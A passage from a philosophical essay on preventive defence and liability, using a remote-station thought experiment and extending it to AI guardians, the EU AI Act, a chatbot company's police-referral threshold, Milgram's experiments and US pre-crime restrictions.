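He leaves open whether their responsibility has any of these effects and says the answer may depend on how freely the soldiers joined and stayed. A conscript who would have gone to prison for refusing has done much less to create the misleading appearance than a volunteer.

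The second and third effects fit the cook well. He wrote down a decision he had really made, so it would be outrageous for him to break the leader's nose at the foot of the aircraft steps and plead that he would have lost his nerve by May. They also help explain the case of Colin, who dropped his plan to burn down the village hall on 20 May but stayed under police supervision until a review on 12 June. In 2005, McMahan noted that Ferzan's account of self-defence requires the other person to be culpable in fact, whatever the defender reasonably believes. If she says the same about prevention, Colin was not liable for those three weeks. But he had bought petrol to kill seven people, so he has little ground to complain that the police took a while to realise he had changed his mind. His complaint would be stronger if he had told them on 21 May and they had ignored him.

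People can mislead others without being responsible for it in this way, as Vince did when he knocked on a door and was mistaken for the brother he resembles. In *The moral grounds of reasonably mistaken self-defense*, Bolinger (2021) argues that some reasonably mistaken acts of self-defense do not violate the apparent attacker's rights, and that this depends on a fair distribution of the risk of unjust harm. She thinks a social norm about signals helps determine what people owe each other here. Pointing a gun at a shopkeeper is an obvious candidate for such a signal, and people can easily avoid sending it. Treating a person's face as a signal would be unfair, because he cannot avoid showing it.

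### Who may resist

Suppose a forecaster tells the leader that the radio operator is 90 percent likely to kill the doctor. In fact, the radio operator would never have hurt her, and he has not plotted anything or done anything else to make the forecast reasonable. If the leader tries to handcuff him, must the radio operator submit?

The radio operator is not responsible for the leader's mistake, so McMahan's reason why the soldiers might have to submit does not apply to him. He therefore seems to keep his right to resist. He could refuse to go, hide until the plane has left, or push the leader away. Killing her would be disproportionate, since he stands to lose only his job and some time in custody.

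The accounts differ on whether the leader becomes liable to this resistance. McMahan's revision protects people from liability only when their target is responsible for their mistake, so it does not protect her. On Strawser's view she is not liable, because she acted permissibly on her evidence. She is not liable on Burri's account either, but Burri notes that people may be permitted to defend themselves even against someone who is not liable, because they may give special weight to their own lives. Other people would not share that permission. If it extends to lesser harms, the radio operator may struggle, but the plumber may not pull the leader off him. Van der Vossen accepts that force can be permissible on both sides, since he thinks Vince may fight back against Annie.

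What the electrician may do is harder to say, because the forecast about him is true. If removing him is the lesser evil, the leader's act is justified on the facts, and McMahan thinks such a justification probably always protects a person from liability to defensive force. In his example, someone steals insulin to save a stranger in a diabetic coma. The owner may not use force to stop the thief, who must still compensate him. On that view, the leader would be liable to resistance from the radio operator but not from the electrician. Yet both men are innocent on Thursday, both sincerely say they would never hurt the doctor, and nobody at the station can tell which of them is right.

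Steinhoff (2012), in *Rights, Liability, and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, rejects McMahan's claim that justification prevents liability. He argues that even soldiers in a justified war are liable to attack if they kill innocent bystanders, because they wrong those people. On this view, both men at the station may resist. That is easier to accept than a right to resist that depends on what a man would have done in July, but it also means that the electrician may obstruct the only plan that will save the doctor.

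### Ten people who might kill

McMahan claims that a man can become liable by seriously considering a murder when there is a 10 percent chance that he will commit it. A simple calculation, which is not McMahan's, illustrates a difficulty with this claim. Suppose ten people in different towns are each deliberating about killing a different person. Each has a 10 percent chance of doing it, independently of the others, and the only way to stop any of them is to kill him now.

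Killing all ten would save 10 × 0.1 = 1 life on average. But there is about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that none of them would have killed anyone, in which case ten people would die and no one would be saved.

| Account | Who is liable to be killed? |
|---|---|
| McMahan, if it is still open what each person will do | Perhaps all ten, because each has wrongfully created a real risk |
| McMahan, if it is already settled what each person will do | Only those who would go on to kill, which is one person on average |
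| Ferzan | Nobody, because none of them has taken a step toward killing |
| Strawser, Burri and Quong | At most those who would go on to kill, because the others never threaten anyone |
| van der Vossen | Nobody, because a 10 percent chance does not justify believing that any of them is about to kill |

If only one of ten people is liable and nobody knows which, killing them all kills nine people who have kept their rights. Doing so to save one life cannot be the lesser evil. McMahan allows soldiers to attack enemies when they cannot tell which are liable, but in his example about 95 percent of the army is liable, compared with 10 percent of the group here.

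The case is harder if all ten are liable. McMahan says that if a thousand fully culpable attackers were queuing outside his door, and each would kill him unless he killed them first, he could permissibly kill all thousand. If there is no limit on how many liable people may be killed to save one person they threaten, it seems that someone may also kill the ten deliberators to save one life on average, or a hundred people who each had a 1 percent chance of killing. The rule is plausible for the queue because McMahan would die if he spared any one of the attackers, whereas sparing one of the deliberators would have a 90 percent chance of harming nobody.

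McMahan could answer that a 10 percent risk is too small to make killing proportionate, since he thinks liability depends partly on the expected harm. But a low probability of harm does not always prevent liability. If a man loaded one bullet into a ten-chambered revolver, spun the cylinder, pointed the gun at a stranger and started to pull the trigger, most people would let the stranger shoot him. If ten such men were threatening ten strangers, killing all the men would also save one life on average, and it would be much less troubling.

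The men with revolvers have decided to impose the risk, whereas the deliberators may still decide against it. This difference is a reason to doubt that deliberation can make anyone liable to be killed, regardless of how many liable people a defender may kill.

McMahan has another way to limit how many people may be harmed in defence. When an attacker is only slightly responsible, he thinks it would be fairest to divide the harm between attacker and defender, if possible. Someone facing paralysis might have to accept losing a finger if this would let her defend herself without paralysing the attacker's arms. When the harm cannot be divided, the attacker is liable to all of it, but some unfairness remains, and with enough attackers the total can outweigh the defender's claim. He denies that any unfairness remains when the attackers are fully culpable. The deliberators are culpable for considering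 a murder, but not for deciding on one, so he could plausibly say that killing each of them would leave a great deal of unfairness.

### Evidence about a person and statistics about a group

Van der Vossen compares two cases with the same probability of liability but different evidence. In the first, Annie knows there is a 90 percent chance that Vince is liable to lethal force, and van der Vossen supposes that this is enough to justify killing Vince. In the second, Annie knows that ninety of a hundred people are about to kill five innocent people and that the other ten are innocent. He thinks she clearly may not kill one of the hundred at random, although that person is also 90 percent likely to be liable. He uses the cases to show that we cannot decide whom to harm by expected value alone.

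He says little about why the cases differ. One explanation is that evidence about Vince, such as a witness who saw him load a gun, probably would not exist if he were innocent. The figure for the group, however, would be the same whichever person Annie picked, so an innocent person among the hundred could do nothing to set himself apart. This explanation depends on how Annie arrived at the 90 percent figure for Vince. If she counted how many men of his age and income turn violent, she would be treating him much like someone picked from the crowd.

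McMahan's army case seems to be a counterexample, since he thinks a soldier may kill an enemy knowing only that 95 percent of the enemy's army is liable. But the enemy has chosen to be in a war zone and to look ready to attack. McMahan denies that group membership alone can make anyone liable, and compares that idea to a terrorist's belief that someone is liable for being an Israeli Jew. The forecast about the electrician falls between these cases. It is based on his own temperament, so the leader is not picking a name at random, but the electrician did not choose his temperament, whereas a volunteer soldier chooses to wear a uniform.

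## Whether an AI guardian could restrain a person on a forecast alone

The station leader has to decide by Thursday because once the plane has gone, nobody can lock a man up at the station or watch him all winter. Suppose the station's operator installs an AI system that can do both. It has a camera in every corridor and a robot outside the doctor's bedroom, and it predicts people's behaviour better than any human forecaster. This would be a small-scale AI guardian, a system with the power to prevent catastrophes by watching and stopping people. Several writers on AI have imagined guardians that would watch the whole world.

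Replacing the leader with an AI doesn't change what the electrician has done, so it can't make him liable if he wasn't already. But the AI may produce better evidence about him and have other ways to keep the doctor alive. Better forecasts make it more tempting to restrain people early, though early restraint is less necessary if the AI is better able to step in later.

### Three proposed guardians

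In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2001) described the Sysop (short for "system operator"), a superintelligent AI that would manage all the matter in the solar system much as an operating system manages a computer. It would do whatever people asked unless the request broke rules that protected others, so it would refuse a request to kill someone.

Yudkowsky thought that if independent communities each had their own superintelligent AI, one of the AIs would eventually be an aggressor. If defences became impenetrable instead, someone could found a community to torture its inhabitants, and nobody could rescue them. The Sysop would step in when someone tried to build such a community.

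In a footnote, Yudkowsky argues that an all-powerful system need not meddle. He considers a man who dislikes interference. The Sysop would let him do anything with the matter he controlled until he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at another person's house, when he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy.

The Sysop would leave the man alone if it merely predicted that he would build the laser, or even if he had already decided to build it. It would stop him when he began making the weapon, which is earlier than most traditional just-war theorists would allow anyone to use force. But he would lose only the laser, and few people would say he had a right to aim one at a neighbour's house. The Sysop could therefore stop him without anyone having to decide whether he was liable to something worse.

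Yudkowsky was guessing that a benevolent AI would choose this restraint. He did not propose a built-in rule against acting earlier, and he thought that even the case for having a Sysop depended on its predicted consequences. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, describes how he later came to urge a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed something less powerful. He worried that advancing technology lets people do more damage with less money, education and intelligence, and asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. His AI Nanny would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes, and would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Within 200 years it would have to give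 up power to a more intelligent AI, which people would meanwhile work out how to build safely.

Goertzel doesn't say when the Nanny could restrain an individual, so we have to infer this from the goals he would give it. One goal is to help abolish involuntary death. That goal alone would be a reason to remove the electrician as soon as the forecast about him was reliable, because he is going to cause such a death.

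Another of the Nanny's goals is to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals. Suppose a student who values her privacy invents a paint that hides people from surveillance cameras. She has threatened nobody, but her paint makes the Nanny less effective. Goertzel's wording permits the Nanny to confiscate the paint or confine the student. She does not seem liable to confinement, because people become liable through wrongful threats to others, and making a guardian's work harder is not by itself such a threat.

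The student's main protection would be the Nanny's strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This might prevent mass arrests, but it would do little to protect one unpopular man. If an AI with an excellent record predicted that a stranger was going to kill someone, most people would probably be content to see him locked up, whereas a right is supposed to protect him even when most people would accept his detention.

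Goertzel calls his AI Nanny proposal "odious", though he thinks the same of government, and he wanted people to think about the idea rather than start building it. An academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would permanently prevent the development of much more intelligent AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom fears that some future invention will make mass destruction cheap and easy. A few people would use it even if they were certain to be caught, so deterrence would not be enough. Halving the number of such people might not help much, since a single one could cause the destruction. Bostrom's paper argues that a general defence against such inventions would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and better ways of solving global coordination problems, though he told the Oxford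 student newspaper Cherwell that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

In one version Cherwell describes, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a kind of necklace with cameras pointing in several directions, and AI monitors the footage. Bostrom aims to stop people who are attempting or have begun preparing for an act of mass destruction. The tags suit this purpose because they record what people do. But a system that had recorded everybody for years would also have a lot of data for predicting what they would do next.

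### Four technicians and a virus

A laboratory keeps a virus that could kill a million people. An AI guardian with an excellent record reports on four of the laboratory's technicians. The table shows whether the guardian may restrain them under each view, assuming that restraint is necessary and proportionate.

| Technician | An attack must have begun or be imminent | Responsibility for a raised risk is enough | A culpable step is needed | A person may be restrained without being liable |
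|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian has never thought of releasing the virus, but the guardian forecasts that she will. | Not liable, because she has attacked nobody | Not liable, because no choice of hers has raised the risk | Not liable, because she has no culpable state of mind | Yes, if this averts a much greater harm |
| Piet is seriously considering it. | Not liable, because he has attacked nobody | Liable, because by considering it he has raised the risk | Not liable, because he has neither decided nor acted | Yes, on the same condition |
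| Gwen has decided to do it and has done nothing about it. | Not liable, because an intention is not an attack | Liable, because her decision has raised the risk | Not liable until she acts on her decision | Yes, on the same condition |
| Saul has decided to do it and has copied the key to the freezer. | Not liable until he is about to release the virus, though Walzer might allow force sooner | Liable, because his decision and his preparations have raised the risk | Liable, because he has acted on a culpable intention | Yes, but he needs to be covered by this only for harm beyond what he is liable to |

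The three views about liability agree only about Marian. She isn't liable on any of them, unless her decision to work with a deadly virus counts as a choice that foreseeably risked her becoming dangerous. McMahan faced the same difficulty with the mechanic's decision to spend the winter at the station. If Marian's decision doesn't count, a guardian that restrains her on the forecast alone needs a lesser-evil justification.

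### A detector of intentions

In 2006, McMahan argued that an intention alone can make someone liable, but that preventive defence is still rarely justified because intentions are private, so the evidence for them is always fallible and almost never good enough to act on. Without discussing AI, he imagined an "intentionometer" that would infallibly detect people's intentions and measure their strength. If we had one, he wrote, the moral and legal status of preventive defence "would be profoundly different".

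A guardian with such a detector would make the most difference in the case of Gwen, who has decided to release the virus but has done nothing observable. On McMahan's view, she is already liable, and the detector would let the guardian know it. If Ferzan requires an act only to prevent abuse by the police, a reliable detector would remove much of that reason, though officials could still lie about a reading unless Gwen had some way to check it. If Gwen keeps her rights until she acts on her decision, the detector would not change her liability.

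The detector could also help people whom the guardian had already restrained. With an intentionometer, the police could have released Colin on the day he gave up his plan to burn down the village hall, and he would not have had to convince anyone that he had changed his mind.

Even a detector that read people's intentions infallibly would not show whether they will act on them. On Thursday it might show that the cook strongly intends to kill the doctor, but not that he will lose his nerve in May. A guardian would still have to predict whether he would keep the intention, and it could be wrong.

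Someone would also have to decide which detected intentions justify restraint, and an accurate detector would not help with that decision. A very sensitive one might pick up soldiers' readiness to obey unjust orders, which is common in armies. McMahan describes this readiness as "a dispositional, conditional, wrongful intention" but does not think it is enough for liability.

If the guardian used the detector on Marian, it would find nothing, because she has not yet formed the intention that the guardian predicts. This would weaken the case for her liability by proving that she was not secretly plotting anything. A forecast that she will form an intention next month is a claim about a choice she has not made. A guardian that combined readings and forecasts into a single risk score could hide this difference. Marian and Gwen might both score 90, although the detector had found a decision to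 kill only in Gwen.

### Waiting until the last moment

The station leader can defend removing the electrician by saying that Thursday is her last chance to protect the doctor. But Thursday isn't her last chance if an AI guardian can stop the electrician at the doctor's door.

Suppose the robot outside the door would fail to stop one attack in 10,000. The forecast gives a 90 percent chance that the electrician will attack, so if he stays, the probability that he kills the doctor is 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 11,000. The Antarctic weather is probably a greater danger to her. Sending him home would remove this small risk but cost him eight months' wages. Stopping him at the door would protect her about as well, so sending him home on Thursday would not be necessary.

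McMahan treats necessity as part of liability, so even the mechanic would seem to keep his right to stay if the robot were good enough. But the mechanic has decided to kill the doctor, and she could reasonably object to bearing even a small risk for his sake. She would find it harder to make that objection about the electrician, who has done nothing to make her unsafe.

Stopping someone early can be gentler than waiting. If the robot has to catch the electrician's arm while he is swinging a knife, it may break the arm, and the doctor will be terrified. A conversation in June might have prevented the attack without hurting anyone. So even a guardian that can act at the last moment should sometimes act earlier. It can then try the mildest measures first and keep the more harmful ones in reserve in case the mild ones fail.

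Intervening at the last moment spares people whom the guardian would otherwise restrain early, but to wait safely the guardian has to see the attack coming, and the surveillance this requires takes some privacy from everyone else. The cameras in the corridors film the plumber as well as the electrician, and the plumber is not liable to being watched. Bostrom's tags would extend the same burden to everyone in the world. If the choice were between confining one person for a month and filming eight billion people for the rest of their lives, many people would prefer the confinement, at least if they were not the person confined.

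The electrician might also have a reason to prefer an early intervention. McMahan remarks that if the boy whose genes make him almost certain to become a serial killer were his own child, he would want the boy locked away for the boy's own sake, so that he did not become a murderer. By the time the robot stops the electrician at the door, he will have tried to kill a friend, whereas he might have chosen to go home if somebody had shown him the forecast on Thursday.

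This is a good reason to tell him about the forecast and offer him a seat on the plane, but a much weaker reason to force him onto it, because people are normally free to reject things that others think would be good for them. It would also be convenient for a guardian to claim that everyone it restrained was better off.

Some acts can't be stopped once they have begun. Rodin's example was a lever that starts a machine. A highly contagious virus is similar, because nobody can recall it after a technician opens the flask. Goertzel considers the most general form of the problem, which is that someone might build a technology smarter than the Nanny. He replies that the Nanny would notice in time, just as an intelligent person would notice what a room full of chimps was making, but it would have to notice before the technology was finished.

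A guardian therefore has to act earlier if an act is irreversible, but that usually means acting at the stage of preparation. Someone who wants to grow a virus or build a dangerous machine has to do weeks of work, most of which a guardian could observe. By the time the guardian had to step in, the person would normally have decided to do wrong and begun to act on that decision. Both McMahan and Ferzan would then consider the person liable. The guardian could have left Marian alone until she ordered the equipment.

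The difficult case is an irreversible act that needs no preparation. Suppose Marian handles an open flask of a virus every morning and could drop it on a sudden impulse. Less than a second might pass between her forming the intention and releasing the virus, and no robot could reliably catch the flask, so a guardian that waits until she has made a culpable choice will act too late. But it could still protect everyone by giving her a job that doesn't involve open flasks.

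### Keeping dangerous things out of reach

Changing Marian's job would restrain her much less than locking her up. The laboratory could do even better by requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens the freezer. This rule would apply to every technician, so it would not single Marian out, and nobody has a right to be alone with a virus that could kill a million people. The rule would therefore require neither liability nor a lesser-evil justification. It would also protect people from technicians whom the guardian had failed to identify.

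The Sysop is an extreme version of the same approach. It can let people think and plan as they like because it controls the matter they would need to make a weapon. A less powerful guardian might achieve some of this by monitoring sales of particular chemicals or the machines that make DNA.

Withholding ordinary things is harder to justify. The electrician needs sharp tools for his work, and there are knives in the station's kitchen. If the guardian refuses him a knife that anyone else may use, it treats him as a potential murderer because of a forecast. The burden is small, and a fairly small danger would outweigh it, but it still restrains a person who is not liable. Taking away everything he could use to kill someone would leave him with very little.

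Restricting access to dangerous ingredients also fails when the ingredients are everywhere. Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. No government could keep those things from people without dismantling the economy. A guardian would instead have to watch what people did with them, and the case for restraining particular people would be much stronger.

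### A 1 percent chance of a million deaths

Suppose that neither waiting nor withholding would work, because Marian could grow the virus at home from things anyone can buy, and the guardian could not tell what she was doing until it was too late. A vaccine will be ready in a month. She has no wish to hurt anyone, but the guardian puts the chance that she will release the virus before then at 1 percent. Confining her for the month would remove the risk.

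If the estimate is right, confining Marian saves 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 lives on average. There is a 99 percent chance that she will lose a month of freedom for nothing. But confining a hundred people like her for a month each would take away a little over eight years of freedom in total and prevent one release on average. Even someone who believes that people's rights are very hard to override could accept that. The guardian would still wrong Marian, and she should receive compensation.

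The lesser-evil case is much stronger here than it usually is for preventive war, because the harm to Marian is small and ends after a month. Without the vaccine, the guardian could make the same calculation at the end of every month, and Marian might spend the rest of her life in confinement without having done anything wrong.

The calculation also justifies acting on much weaker forecasts. Suppose a month's confinement is a thousandth as bad as death, which would make 83 years of confinement about as bad as being killed. Suppose too that the guardian may confine someone who is not liable only if the expected benefit is at least a thousand times the harm. Even on these demanding assumptions, the confinement would have to save only 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 life on average. With a million lives at stake, the guardian could confine anyone who had more than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing the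 virus.

Nobody could test whether a forecast of one in a million was accurate, and even the 1 percent figure would be very hard to check. To find out whether people with Marian's score release the virus 1 percent of the time, someone would have to leave hundreds of them alone and count how many released it. The guardian's excellent record must therefore come from predicting more common crimes, and an AI that is good at predicting burglaries may be bad at predicting who will release a virus.

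Shaw's objection to detaining people on the basis of weak research applies here. If the 1 percent estimate comes from a method that nobody has been able to test on catastrophes, the justification for confining Marian may be in doubt, even though the expected number of lives saved is very large. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, confinement would still save a hundred lives on average. That is enough to justify confining her for a month if there is good evidence that the true risk is at least 0.01 percent, but not if the evidence is also compatible with a risk of almost zero.

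The guardian should also ask for Marian's consent before confining her. If it explains the forecast and offers her a month in a comfortable house on full pay, she may well agree. If she finds the evidence convincing and still refuses to take any precautions, she will have knowingly chosen to expose a million people to the risk, which could make her liable on McMahan's view. But she might reasonably disbelieve a prediction that she will do something she finds horrifying, and then her refusal would show little about her. Telling her about the virus might also give her the idea.

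### Current law and company rules

Nobody has built an AI Nanny, but European law already restricts AI forecasts of crime. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

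The article would probably prohibit a forecast about the electrician that relied only on his temperament. It would be less likely to stop the police from using AI to help investigate the mechanic after somebody found the copied key. This distinction is close to the one McMahan and Ferzan draw between a prediction about someone and something he has done. But because of the word "solely", a forecast that relied mostly on a man's personality and partly on what he had bought might escape the prohibition, even if he had bought nothing unusual.

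AI companies face a related question when people use their systems to discuss violence. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The shooting, on 10 February 2026, killed eight people and injured at least 25. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said its automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered referring it to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities.

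OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that the threshold for referring a user to the police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". This resembles the traditional view of self-defence, but a referral usually does much less harm than an attack or a long confinement. Officers might only visit and ask questions, so it is hard to see why the danger should have to be imminent. A company could justify a lower threshold without claiming that the user had lost any rights.

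Referrals can still do serious harm. Armed police might arrive at the home of somebody writing a thriller, and people struggling with violent thoughts might stop talking about them. Nobody can judge the right threshold from the Tumbler Ridge case alone, because that would also require knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

OpenAI has since changed its position. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, a news report, quotes the company as saying it would refer the same account to the police "if it were discovered today". According to DW, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not having alerted them. The second account also shows that withholding a tool from a dangerous person is a weak safeguard when that person can easily get it again.

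OpenAI said it had banned the first account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". That phrase could cover anything from deliberation to preparation, so it does not establish whether the user was already liable to restraint in June 2025. But the reviewers were at least considering something the user had done. A company that reported people because their ordinary conversations resembled those of past killers would be acting on a forecast alone, and OpenAI's statements about Tumbler Ridge do not describe such a system.

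## What would follow if a forecast were enough

Someone might argue that the electrician is liable because he is so likely to kill the doctor. On this view, the forecast principle, a sufficiently probable future wrong makes a person liable now, whether or not he has decided to commit it. The principle has some appeal, since the doctor is in as much danger from the electrician as from the mechanic. It also implies that the leader would owe the electrician nothing for sending him home.

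A strange consequence doesn't always refute a principle, because a defender can sometimes add a limit that avoids it or accept it as necessary to keep the doctor alive.

### How many people would be liable

McMahan rejected liability for a mere disposition because Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest it would make most people liable. Milgram ran them at Yale in 1961 and 1962. As *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes the design, volunteers believed they were helping with a study of learning. Each played a teacher, who read out word pairs and gave a learner an electric shock for every mistake, at a higher voltage each time. The shocks were fake, and the learner was working for Milgram. In the best-known version, the learner was out of sight and the teacher heard recorded protests and cries of pain.

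In that version, 25 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. (Many accounts give the figure as 65 percent, which is the rate in some closely related versions.)

Later work makes "most people" look too strong. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6 percent went to the maximum. The rate depended heavily on the situation:

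| Version | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The teacher chose the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |
| Two other teachers, who were actors, refused to continue | 4 of 40 |
| The teacher held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The learner cried out from another room | 25 of 40 |
| Another person gave the shocks while the volunteer read the words | 37 of 40 |

Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, adds that Milgram adjusted his procedure until many people complied, and that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. Someone who complied because he thought the shocks were fake has not shown that he would electrocute anyone. Lönnqvist still accepts that the experiments show how much a situation can influence people. McMahan's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because it would be almost as absurd for a third of the population to be liable.

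But the argument is against liability for a disposition, and the forecast principle is narrower. Most people who would give a lethal shock under orders will never receive such an order, so a good forecaster would put the chance that they will kill anyone close to zero. Someone who accepts the forecast principle can therefore agree with McMahan about Milgram's volunteers.

The narrower principle has an odd result too, because it can make a person's liability depend on someone else's decision. Suppose an experimenter who uses real shocks recruits forty people on Monday for sessions on Friday, and on Tuesday he decides which version of the experiment to run. Judging by Milgram's results, each recruit is about 92 percent likely to help kill a learner if another person will give the shocks, but 2.5 percent likely if the recruits will choose the voltage. If the threshold for liability is 90 percent,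 the experimenter's decision makes either all forty recruits liable or none of them, while they are at work and know nothing about it.

The police should stop the experimenter instead, if they can. If they can't find him, locking up the recruits until Saturday might well be the lesser evil, but it is much harder to believe that the recruits would have no right to complain.

The forecast principle also has to specify how probable the wrong must be. If greater harm can make up for lower probability, Marian may be liable at a probability of 1 percent, because her virus could kill a million people. Her colleagues may then be liable at one in ten thousand. There is even a tiny chance that the doctor will kill the electrician, so everyone would be slightly liable to everyone else, and "liable" would no longer pick out people who had lost a right that others kept.

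A fixed threshold of 90 percent would prevent this, but it would exclude Marian. The principle would then not cover unlikely catastrophes, where acting on a forecast is most tempting. The principle's wide scope doesn't show that it is false, but a defender who keeps the threshold high still needs a lesser-evil justification for confining Marian.

### People who could do nothing to avoid it

A high threshold does not protect the few people whose forecast risk is above it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the law should punish people only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. People can then avoid punishment by keeping the law and plan their lives accordingly. Under the forecast principle, the electrician is not protected by having kept every rule at the station.

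Hart was writing about punishment, as were Pufendorf and Yaffe when they discussed penalties a person could have avoided, and defence may be different. McMahan thinks a conscientious driver is liable to be killed even though she cannot stop her car from hitting a pedestrian. But she could have stayed at home. McMahan also considers a man whose government forces him into the army, gives him a rank and locks him in a military prison if he resists. The man did not choose to be a soldier, and McMahan denies that his membership in the army can make him liable to preventive attack. The forecast principle would make him liable today if he were going to give in next month and fight in an unjust war.

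A defender can answer that the doctor has no control either, and that being murdered is much worse than losing a job. But comparing these burdens supports removing the electrician only as the lesser evil. It could also justify sending the doctor home, if that were less burdensome and protected her equally well, though nobody would say she was liable.

The principle looks worse the further ahead people can forecast. In McMahan's Future Killer Case, the boy's genes make it more than 99 percent likely that he will become a serial killer. Doctors could presumably find the same genes in a newborn baby. Under the forecast principle, the baby is already liable, so if nothing milder would work, the state could keep her locked up for life without wronging her.

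Restricting the principle to people old enough to make responsible choices would protect the baby, but the restriction needs an explanation. If the ability to choose matters because people can use it to keep their rights, it should matter that the electrician has not used it badly. If the ability matters only because it makes the future killing a wrong, there is no reason to exempt the baby now, since she will have the ability by the time she kills.

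As McMahan says, even people who would lock up the boy have to concede that this treats him unjustly. A principle that makes the baby liable implies that harming the baby would not be unjust. That is less believable than anything the principle could help to explain about the electrician, so the implication comes close to refuting the principle, even though someone could consistently accept it.

### Applying the principle to the people who run the guardian

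McMahan proposed that supporters of any doctrine of preventive war should be able to accept what it implies when everyone applies it. He thought the Bush administration failed this test, because its reasons for attacking Iraq would also have allowed other states to attack the United States.

The administration could have replied that only a threat of *unjust* attack counts, and that any threats the United States made were justified responses to others. McMahan answers that many countries had good reason to disagree, including Chile, Guatemala and Vietnam, where he thinks the United States had intervened or fought unjustly. He adds that most people in most countries have the same "patriotic delusions" about their own side. When Bush later defended the war by saying that the world was safer with Saddam Hussein in a cell, McMahan pointed out that the world would also be safer with many other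 people in prison, but that this doesn't justify imprisoning them.

In a note, McMahan mentions the legal philosopher David Luban's doubt about this kind of argument, which is that moral principles apply to everyone because people are equals, and it is less obvious that states are. The owners of an AI guardian can't rely on this doubt, since they are people.

Suppose Ruth is an engineer who can change the guardian's instructions. The guardian forecasts a 95 percent chance that she will use it next year to lock up a man who is suing her. She has no such plan and has never thought of using the guardian to win a dispute. Under the forecast principle, she is liable now. Her employer could take away her access, and could confine her if that were the only way to stop her. She might object, like the electrician, that she hasn't done anything.

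Ruth could pass McMahan's test by handing over her password. The principle would then be consistent, but it would restrict the people who most want to use it. Caruso opposes pre-emptive detention partly because he expects governments to misuse it, which is itself a forecast of wrongdoing. If that forecast is accurate enough, the officials who would run such a system are already liable to lose their power over it.

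In practice, owners would be tempted to exempt themselves. They would choose the threshold and might be the only people to see the forecasts about their own conduct, so someone independent would have to run those forecasts and be able to act on them. A defender can easily accept this requirement, because it makes the guardian safer without changing the principle.

A more serious problem arises when two forecasts depend on each other. Suppose two countries each have a guardian. Neither country would attack without a reason, but each will destroy the other's guardian next month because it expects the other to strike first. Neither can protect itself in any other way. If the first country's attack would be wrong, the second is entitled to prevent it, so the second's attack would not be wrong. If the first country's attack would not be wrong, that can only be because the second's attack would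 be wrong. So exactly one of the attacks would be wrong, even though the two countries' situations are identical.

Rodin's conspiracy paradox raises a similar difficulty for people who think that planning an attack makes a state liable, but they can at least ask who started planning first. The forecast principle ignores what either side has done, so its defender could decide between the two countries only by bringing back their past conduct, such as which of them first refused inspections. So even by the standards of someone who finds the principle attractive, a forecast is not always enough.

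### Keeping the measures mild

A defender's best response is to make the principle much more modest. It would permit only mild, temporary measures, and the guardian would compensate people for them. It would never permit anyone to kill the electrician or imprison the baby for life.

Anyone who says the person is owed compensation gives up the claim that he is liable, since a liable person has no right to compensation. The resulting position is close to the view that others may restrain a person who has kept all his rights. That view is more plausible, but it depends on preventive measures staying mild, and there is some evidence about whether they do.

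*Pre-Crime Restraints* (Daskal, 2014) examines American restrictions short of custody that aim to prevent future crimes. One is the No Fly List, which bans suspected terrorists from aircraft. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that challenged the list in court, says the government's defence of it relied on "predictive judgments". On 11 September 2001, the list's precursor had twelve names. By February 2012 the No Fly List reportedly had about 21,000, including some 500 American citizens.

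A separate list, which blocks the finances of suspected terrorists and their supporters, grew from 27 people and organisations in 2001 to more than 700 by September 2013. An American resident on it needed a government licence to buy groceries or pay rent. Daskal argues that restrictions this complete amount to imprisonment.

Daskal calls the process a "one-way ratchet" and offers several explanations for it. Courts demand few safeguards because they don't regard the restrictions as punishment or detention. Officials also risk more by letting a terrorist through than by stopping a harmless person. A senior transport-security official, explaining a decision to revoke pilots' licences, wrote that "it was important to err on the side of caution".

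Getting off a list was difficult too. When Daskal was writing, the government would not tell people whether they were on the No Fly List, even after airline staff had turned them away. They could complain, but they had to guess what they were supposed to disprove. They also had to show that they would not do something in the future, which Daskal thinks is almost impossible.

Sex-offender laws spread in a similar way. At first they required small groups of offenders to register with the authorities, but they came to include people convicted of consensual sex as teenagers or of urinating in public. In Oklahoma, registered offenders could not live within 2,000 feet of a school or park, or work in an ice-cream van. Daskal cites a study that followed nearly 10,000 sex offenders after their release from prison and found that police rearrested 5.3 percent of them for another sex crime within three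 years. The share who reoffended was probably higher, because some crimes never lead to an arrest, but rules that cover every offender still burden many who would never have offended again. The electrician would have even more reason to object than these people, because he has not committed an offence.

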